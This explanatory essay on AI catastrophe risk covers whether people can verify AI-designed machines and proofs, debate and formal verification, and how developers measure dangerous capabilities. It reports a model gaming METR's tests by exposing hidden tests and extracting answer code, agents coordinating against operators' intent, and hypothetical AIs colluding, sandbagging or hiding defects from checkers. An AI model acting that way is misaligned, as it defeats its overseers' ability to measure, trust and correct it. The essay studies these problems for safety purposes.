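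These rates show how much experiments help. If a machine has ten designed parts, each with a 46% chance of working, a designer who can't test anything gets a working machine about once in 2,360 attempts. A designer who can test each part separately needs about 22 tests to find ten that work. To succeed nine times out of ten without testing, the designer would need parts with a 99% chance of working. Success rates rose from 19% to 46% in two years, though on different targets, which makes 99% less far-fetched than it used to be, at least for proteins that only have to stick to something. A self-copying machine would need its parts to move and work together, and no published success rate covers that.

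In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that seemed to go further. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* says that its model Claude found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of one kind of enzyme. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to an odd-looking gene.

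Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared that research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them, according to The Insider's Russian-language report. Nobody outside the company has been able to settle the dispute, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

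Whoever found the pattern first found it in existing measurements and did not design anything. If Claude did find it unaided, that gives Yudkowsky's view a little support, because almost nobody had noticed the pattern in data that was already available. But what the enzymes do is still unknown, and finding out will take laboratory experiments. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists do all the laboratory work.

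### Laboratories, time and helpers

On this evidence, a system might design useful protein parts with few experiments, perhaps eventually with none. Getting from proteins to diamond-like machines would almost certainly take many experiments. A system trying to build such machines would therefore need access to laboratories, time to wait for results and, in most laboratories, people to do the work.

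Waiting for experiments may slow the project more than anything else. Suppose it needs 200 rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before, and a round takes two weeks. The project would take nearly eight years, and extra laboratories wouldn't shorten it much. If better reasoning cut the number of rounds to 20, it would take about nine months. More computation can therefore replace a lot of experimental work. Even if it still needed some experiments, an AI with far better reasoning than ours could be dangerously fast.

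Each round of experiments also gives people a chance to notice the work. Suppliers see the orders, technicians see the results, and someone has to dispose of failed batches. The post on nanobots concludes that willing operators could delay this step by years, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world, and study very capable systems in the meantime. That seems reasonable if people are looking. Many DNA manufacturers screen orders by comparing them with known toxins and germs, but a new kind of machine might not resemble those. Agents can also coordinate in ways their operators didn't intend, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they organised themselves on a board that OpenAI had never meant them to have.

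The AI may not need to experiment in secret. Developers who wanted nanotechnology for a pivotal act would give the system a laboratory and carry out its instructions, and the post warns that this would make a badly aligned AI much more dangerous. People could watch the experiments, but they would still have to understand what the system was building.

The post's writer thinks there are far easier ways to kill most people than nanotechnology, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, though most of them would leave an AI with nobody to run its power stations or make its chips. That drawback would deter only an AI that cares about its own future. The need for experiments therefore raises the capability an AI would need to cause a catastrophe with nanotechnology, but not the capability it would need for other methods.

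The need for experiments and human help may only temporarily raise the capability level at which a system becomes dangerous. According to the post, its argument will probably weaken as factories and robots need fewer people and other researchers fill in the missing facts about nanomachines. The Insider reports that Anthropic is using its new laboratory partly to study whether AI can run laboratory robots with very little human help. If it can, a system could need fewer helpers than its predecessors without being any better at thinking.

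## Can people check a design they could not have made?

The people who run an AI's laboratory could examine each design before building it and reject any they can't approve. This is a good safeguard if checking a design takes much less skill than producing it, and for many problems it does. For example, a Sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check.

Computer scientists describe such problems with a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In 3-SAT, a standard example, the question is whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules, where each rule is met by any of three positions ("switch 4 on, or switch 9 off, or switch 20 on"). A hundred switches have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings. Finding one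 that works may take a very long time, but anyone given it can check it by going through the list once.

Nobody has proved that finding a solution must be much harder than checking one, though most experts expect it. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the common assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that OpenAI's claimed method takes less than exponential time but more than any fixed power of the input size. It would therefore narrow the gap between finding and checking without closing it.

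Safety is a different kind of question, because it asks whether a machine is harmless in every situation. No single situation can show this, even when people have the finished design. If 100 yes-or-no conditions affect the machine, there are again about 10³⁰ combinations, and testing a trillion of them leaves almost all of them untested. Asking whether the machine does harm in at least one situation more closely resembles an NP question, because one harmful situation is enough to prove that it does, provided that people can predict what the machine would do and recognise the harm.

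A short proof can sometimes cover every case at once. For example, an engineer can show that a beam holds any load up to a limit without testing each load. But most computer scientists doubt that every true claim about all cases has a short proof. Proving a design harmless also requires an exact definition of harm, and nobody has written one as exact as Sudoku's definition of a solved puzzle.

### From a theorem to a nanomachine

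A theorem is the easiest of the outputs discussed here to check. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks every step. The result doesn't depend on the author's intelligence or motives, and a wrong proof does no damage while the computer is checking it.

An enzyme needs a physical trial, but the trial can be small. A technician puts a little of the enzyme in a tube and measures how fast the reaction runs. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The trials only cover what the technician measures, so they show how well the enzyme works in the tube but give little evidence about what it would do in a river.

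If someone could design a self-copying nanomachine, its first real use would be part of the test. If the operators let one machine copy itself in a sealed vessel for about 20 doublings, they would have a million machines. If one copy in a billion has a dangerous defect, they will almost certainly see none. After 50 doublings in the open there would be about 10¹⁵ machines, a million of them defective. A designer that wanted to deceive the operators could do more harm by making the machines change their behaviour at the 40th generation, after the trial has ended. Operators can reduce these risks by running longer trials or by demanding machines that can't copy themselves outside the vessel, but then they have to check that restriction too.

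### When a proof is enough

In September 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if some pivotal act needed only an AI that proved theorems, without having to explain them to people, building one would immediately become the obvious top research priority. He said he still wouldn't know how to build it safely.

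Asking an AI for formal proofs is attractive because nobody would have to trust the AI or read its arguments. A simple program would check the proof, and the AI wouldn't need to understand its users. To describe a case where this would be enough, Yudkowsky had to imagine aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof. Without such a trade, a theorem doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. People could use proofs to make software harder to attack, which would be valuable, but a rival company could still train its own system on its own computers.

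AIs now produce such proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, and reported that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. Nobody has suggested a pivotal act that any of these results makes possible.

Even here, people have to do some of the checking. With Lean, no one has to trust the model, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose someone asks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns sums of powers of positive whole numbers, and forgets to exclude zero. Lean will then accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a valid answer. Lean also can't show that a result is new or that the credit is fair. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from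 recent papers without citing them properly.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, along with a long paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the two and found that they don't match. In Lemma 8.6 and elsewhere, the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions may change than OpenAI's paper does.

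According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore probably stands, but anyone reading the paper would be studying an argument that no computer had checked. The same mismatch would be much more serious for a machine, because operators who approve a nanomachine after reading a clear description are safe only if the factory builds what the description says.

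### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and most took about three hours of computing by its ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. People had to check the rest by reading them.

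OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

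The seventeen corrections and withdrawals are about 2% of the total, but they include only errors that people had found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean version.

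Even specialists have found the papers hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He understood so little of the paper that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. The older, weaker model may have caught a real error, or it may have rejected a correct result because it couldn't follow it. Nobody can tell which without a Lean version or an expert willing to work through the paper.

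Later that month OpenAI held back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. OpenAI says that the model found the 3-SAT proof on 16 October and that the proof checker Lean had checked it by the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis.

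These cases support the hopeful view when a machine can do the checking, because formal proof kept up with an AI working near or beyond the limits of human mathematics. They are much less encouraging when people have to do the checking, since an AI that needs three hours for a result can easily produce results faster than experts can read them. Nobody has suggested that the model was trying to hide its mistakes, which would have made checking harder still.

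### The dispute over checking before use

In *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky claims that no output of a general AI could save the world and also be something people can check before they use it. He argues that if people need an AI to find a plan, the plan relies on at least one fact they didn't know, that its actions lead to the outcome they want. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else those actions will do. He adds that nobody could guarantee they had foreseen every effect of a plan even if it came from a hostile human as clever as themselves.

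He compares this to a thirteenth-century engineer receiving the plans for an air conditioner. The engineer could inspect every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on laws of physics that nobody knew yet.

This argument is convincing for a design that comes without an explanation, but people can also learn. An AI could explain the physics, and the engineer could test it with a sealed pot of gas. The claim that people can't check a plan they couldn't have found is also too strong as a general rule, since they can check a solution to a 3-SAT problem that they couldn't have solved. Yudkowsky's case depends on the plan acting in a world that people understand poorly, where they don't know which side effects to look for.

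Around 1930 chemists introduced CFCs, gases that don't burn and aren't poisonous, to replace refrigerants that had killed people. They checked for the dangers they knew about. In 1974 two other chemists worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, by a process that nobody in 1930 had thought to test for. No one was trying to hide the harm, and people had decades to find it.

In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano called the claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Most people can tell that a phone works without being able to build one, and a referee can assess a paper in far less time than it took to write. He thought this would also hold for an AI's contributions to alignment research.

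John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied with the example of portable air conditioners. Many have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside replaces it through gaps and doors. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it excellent reviews. Christiano thought Wentworth overstated how much this reduces the cooling. But even if Christiano was right, the example shows that people can use a product every day, with nobody deceiving them, and miss a flaw that a physics student could explain.

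Wentworth also pointed out that for some tasks, producing a solution is easier than checking one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. Similarly, a careful programmer can write simple code whose safety is easy to see, while a reviewer given a million lines of code may never be sure it is safe. This suggests asking the AI only for designs that are easy to check and rejecting the rest. That rule may exclude the most powerful designs, and how much it excludes is probably what matters most in this dispute.

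The three views predict different results if researchers hide flaws in designs and ask experts to find them. If Christiano is right, reviewers should find most of the flaws with a small part of the effort that went into the design, even as the designer improves. If Wentworth is right, results should differ greatly between fields, and reviewers should do badly wherever a flaw causes no symptom they would notice, however much they are paid. If Yudkowsky is right, the share of flaws found should fall sharply once the designer knows a field much better than its reviewers, and their success against weaker designers would give little warning of this.

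### Experts judge an AI's research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts can assess research by an AI. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments, and had to write its own paper on each question. An author of the original paper then graded the result as a conference submission.

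The agent did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. But the authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data and concluded that no such method worked. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults.

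This fits Christiano's view fairly well. The reviewers could say what was wrong with the work after days rather than months of reviewing, even though it was long, dense and badly written. However, they had already spent months on the same questions, and nobody has that preparation for a machine beyond human design. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented its results, and rejecting poor, honest work is much easier than finding one deliberate flaw in excellent work.

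Ordinary reviewers are also less reliable than these. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the process.

The agent used a copy of itself as a referee. In about fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models can judge research better than they can produce it. They add that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that verdict too much weight.

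Experts had little trouble checking the study's research, which was well below their own standard, but a great deal of trouble checking the mathematical proofs, which may well be correct. This suggests the trend Yudkowsky would expect, though two studies in different fields can't establish it.

### Debate as help for the judge

If people can't find a flaw themselves, another AI might show it to them. Debate, the training method that Shah and Byrnes discussed, is meant to do this. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

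Suppose one debater claims to know the total of about a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The debater states a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points out which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, one number remains, and the judge looks it up. The judge can check the whole sum by looking at one number because the opponent picks out a wrong half in each round.

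Irving and colleagues formally compared a judge who reads evidence alone with one who hears a debate. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle questions in NP by reading evidence alone. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every question in a much larger class called PSPACE. That class includes the question of whether a machine is harmless in every situation, provided that the situations and the harm are exactly defined. One debater claims that the machine is harmless, and the other wins if it can name a situation in which the machine causes harm.

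Perfect debaters don't exist, and the opponent may not be able to find the harmful situation. In 2020, after trials with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano described a related problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and each looks 99.9% certain. The honest debater can say that there is likely a mistake somewhere, but that is just as true of many sound arguments of the same length. If only one step is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps has a 1% chance of finding it.

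In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, and the prover has to say which probabilities are too high or too low. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the mistake itself. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. We don't yet know how many real arguments are stable in that sense. A machine that fails if any one of 100,000 joins fails looks like a difficult case.

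Experiments so far show that debate helps people judge answers, but not that it works when the debaters are far more capable than the judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AIs debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine, but such evidence won't exist for a machine nobody has built.

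*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how well weaker AIs could supervise one rated 400 points higher on the scale used in chess, where a gap that size means the stronger player scores about ten points in eleven. Even with the best chain of intermediate supervisors, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding a deliberate weakness in computer code. Finding the weakness is more like inspecting a design, and 10% is far too low if the first failure could be a catastrophe.

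*AGI Ruin* adds that the AIs might cooperate with each other instead of with the judge. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to make staples, and another that checks the design and secretly wants to make paperclips. If each could verify how the other reasons, the designer could promise the checker a share of the universe for approving the design. He limits this to AIs well above human level. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without being able to verify each other's reasoning, but nobody was rewarding them for exposing each other. Developers could make cooperation harder by using differently trained AIs and preventing private messages between them. These measures should work better against today's systems than against the ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

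### Proofs about physical machines

Another approach is to extend formal proof from mathematics to things that act in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable.
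3. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least a proven limit on the chance that it doesn't.

An untrusted AI could do the hard work of finding the proof, since a simple program would check it. That work used to take an enormous amount of human labour. The team that proved the core of the seL4 operating system correct in 2009 spent about 20 person-years on 8,700 lines of code. If models can now formalise a major result in a day, the labour required may soon stop being the main obstacle.

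The usual objection is that the proof holds in the real world only if the world model is accurate. Programmers who prove that software is secure normally assume that a bit of memory changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer, and in 2015 security researchers at Google used it to take full control of a laptop. No proof contained a mistake, but the chips didn't behave as modelled. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with formal proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs, caused by things like wrong assumptions about the surrounding software.

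A world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can cover a range of possibilities, such as every impurity up to 1%, so that the proof holds whichever one is present. But each extra possibility makes a proof harder to find, and some designs that are safe in reality won't be safe across the whole range. A strong optimiser would also be searching for the model's errors, as it would with the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed.

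For a computer chip or a train signal, the world model can be small, and engineers already use formal proofs for both. For a nanomachine in the open air, it would have to include a lot of chemistry and biology, and perhaps human behaviour. If an AI wrote that model because people couldn't, they would again have to check something they could not have made. The model may still be easier to check than the design, because people can test its predictions in many small experiments before they rely on it.

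### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that no method could ever verify that an AI is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give the mathematical basis for this claim. They assume that people have already written a program that correctly classifies any AI output as acceptable or unacceptable, given the input. They ask whether a verifier could examine any AI's code and always decide correctly whether that program would classify all the AI's outputs as acceptable.

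No verifier can correctly classify every program as aligned or misaligned. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs a copy of it on the program's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the program gives an unacceptable output, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only acceptable outputs, so the verifier is wrong either way. This is a case of Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute.

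The theorem is about arbitrary programs. It rules out a verifier that decides every program correctly, but permits one that approves some safe programs, never approves a dangerous one, and returns "unknown" for the rest. Developers who rejected every "unknown" program would lose some safe systems but accept no dangerous ones. Melo and colleagues likewise recommend building AIs from parts and operations with proven properties, instead of trying to verify a finished system of unknown design.

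They also note that the theorem's obstacle disappears for a system that always stops. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size, so in principle someone could test every input. In practice there are far too many, since there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of just 28 by 28 dots. An agent that runs a network in a loop may never stop, so the obstacle returns unless the number of steps is limited.

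For a system that stops, Melo and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard than verification. The judge examines each output before anyone uses it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output is then acceptable by the judge's standard, however the AI works inside. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Lean can already do most of the judging for a theorem, but for a nanomachine the judge would have to predict what the machine will do once released.

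## How would anyone know that a system had reached the danger level?

Developers find out what a system can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results, so it is hard to tell whether a system can produce good designs when nobody can judge the designs. In chess, the final position determines the score. But suppose a developer asks a model for ten designs of a self-copying molecular machine, and the fourth would work. Nobody can build any of them yet, and all ten look equally strange to chemists. The developer records ten failures, the same result as for a model whose designs were all nonsense.

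People can score a system on a task they can't do themselves if someone has already measured the answer. In CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein shapes, the organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 demonstrated its accuracy there in 2020. This method can't be used when the task concerns a machine that doesn't exist, because there is nothing to measure.

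### What a failed test rules out

Even with a perfect scorer, a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, different tools or more time.

Repeating the test helps, but slowly. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually dismiss any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely, which leads to the "rule of three":

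highest success rate still plausible after n failures ≈ 3 / n

A system that fails a task 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 10%, which would give it an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 more tries. Much lower rates also matter when developers run many copies. A test of 30 tries would miss a success rate of one in 1,000 about 97% of the time, but 30,000 agents with that rate would succeed about 30 times in a run on the scale of OpenAI's ExploitGym test.

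The bound gets weaker if the examiners overlook some successes. If they recognise only a share r of them, the formula becomes:

highest success rate still plausible ≈ 3 / (n × r)

If a system appears to fail all 30 tries and examiners recognise half of all successes, its true success rate could still be as high as 20%. If they recognise only one in ten, the formula gives an upper limit of 100%, so the 30 apparent failures rule out almost nothing. For the design of molecular machines, the share of successes that examiners would recognise, r, is probably close to zero at present, so running more tests would not help.

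### Getting the best out of a model

Better prompts, better tools and more computing time can raise a model's score without further training. A model that solves a task 5% of the time solves it 64% of the time if it gets 20 tries and there is a way to pick out a successful one. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

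A test can also understate a model's capability if its time limit is too short. A 40-hour limit on AISI's network test would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures. Or a model might underperform on purpose.

Developers can allow for all this by acting well before the tests show danger. An early version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a safety margin wide enough for a sixfold increase in scale. According to the same log entry, Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. A margin also fails if capabilities jump by more than it allows for, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

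### When the tasks run out

METR's time horizon is the best-known general measure of what AI agents can do. METR estimates how long each task in its collection would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* stresses that the figure measures human working time, not how long the model runs. The scale therefore has no natural place for a task that no person has ever completed.

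According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. With so few tasks, a model could pass all five with a true success rate of only 55% on tasks of that kind, or fail all five with a rate of 45%. METR therefore gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and calls measurements in that range unstable.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a different problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

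| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

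METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures makes sense if the question is whether Sol can do honest software work, but finding a hidden answer is also a skill that safety testers have reason to care about. Cheating also means that a score is no longer a safe lower bound, because undetected cheating makes the score overstate what the model can do honestly.

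Even so, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the best evidence available, but a trend can't reveal a model that has jumped ahead of it, which is the kind of model people most need a test to catch.

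OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also warns that it could become more worried if future models visibly misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Biology, where one test takes months

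Biology is the closest existing case to a capability that takes a lot of work to check. A written exam can test whether a model knows how to grow cells, but finding out whether its advice helps someone who has never grown them requires laboratory work.

Hong and others (2026) ran the main trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the other 76 to use only ordinary internet sources. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

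The trial found no significant difference, but so few participants succeeded that it could easily have missed a real one. The results are compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate by almost four fifths or nearly tripling it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

The researchers also pooled the results for the individual tasks to get more data, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. These results suggest a small benefit and are weak evidence against a large one.

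The trial gives little evidence about later models, however precise its result. The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. Anthropic, which supported the trial, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

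Anthropic called its position in biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high.

The same thing is likely to happen with any capability that people can't test directly. If a model is weak, easier tests are enough to rule the capability out. A model that can't answer undergraduate chemistry questions almost certainly can't invent a molecular factory, so people didn't need to test whether GPT-3 could design one. But once a model passes all the easier tests, its scores no longer show whether it has only mastered the textbooks or can also do something new.

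### How developers set their levels

A developer's threshold marks the capability level at which the developer expects to need stronger safeguards, so it should be a good deal lower than the danger level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and then Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

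The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level is vague, and that it depends on AI automating attacks even though AI might help human attackers enormously before it can do that. It adds that the Critical level "sounds extremely high". OpenAI had a model at that level within 17 months of publishing the framework.

Progress towards that level was fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach the High level.

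On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. AISI's later network test fits the second half of the definition fairly well, except that it had no live defenders.

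In cybersecurity, the move from "cannot rule out" to a firm judgement took less than four weeks. In biology, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 and was still unsure nine months later whether its models had passed the threshold. Much of the difference probably comes from how the tests are scored. A tester knows at once whether a model has taken control of a computer, while a biology trial takes months and may still be inconclusive.

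Anthropic sets a higher level for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model reaches this level when it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing such weapons. A well-funded team could then do the whole job with the model, without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

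The wording is recent. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is more specific but also seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help such a team without replacing a specialist.

Evaluators can't test for this level directly, because nobody should develop a new weapon to find out whether a model can. The trial with novices doesn't settle the question either, because following a known procedure is a different skill from inventing something. Anthropic accepts that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, which leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

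Anthropic's threshold for AI research relied less on testing. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year of progress equals a ninefold increase in computation, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, equal to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from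 current models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one describes a single model and the other forecasts the company's progress.

A forecast can provide a warning before any dangerous model exists, unlike a test of a finished model. But it is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on a company's expectations about its own unreleased work.

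### The cost of "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's August statement about Astra reversed the usual burden of proof. Developers ordinarily add safeguards once a test shows a dangerous capability, but under the "cannot rule out" standard they add them unless the evidence excludes one. This standard is safer because tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do, and the argument for it is strongest where the first dangerous use could do irreversible harm.

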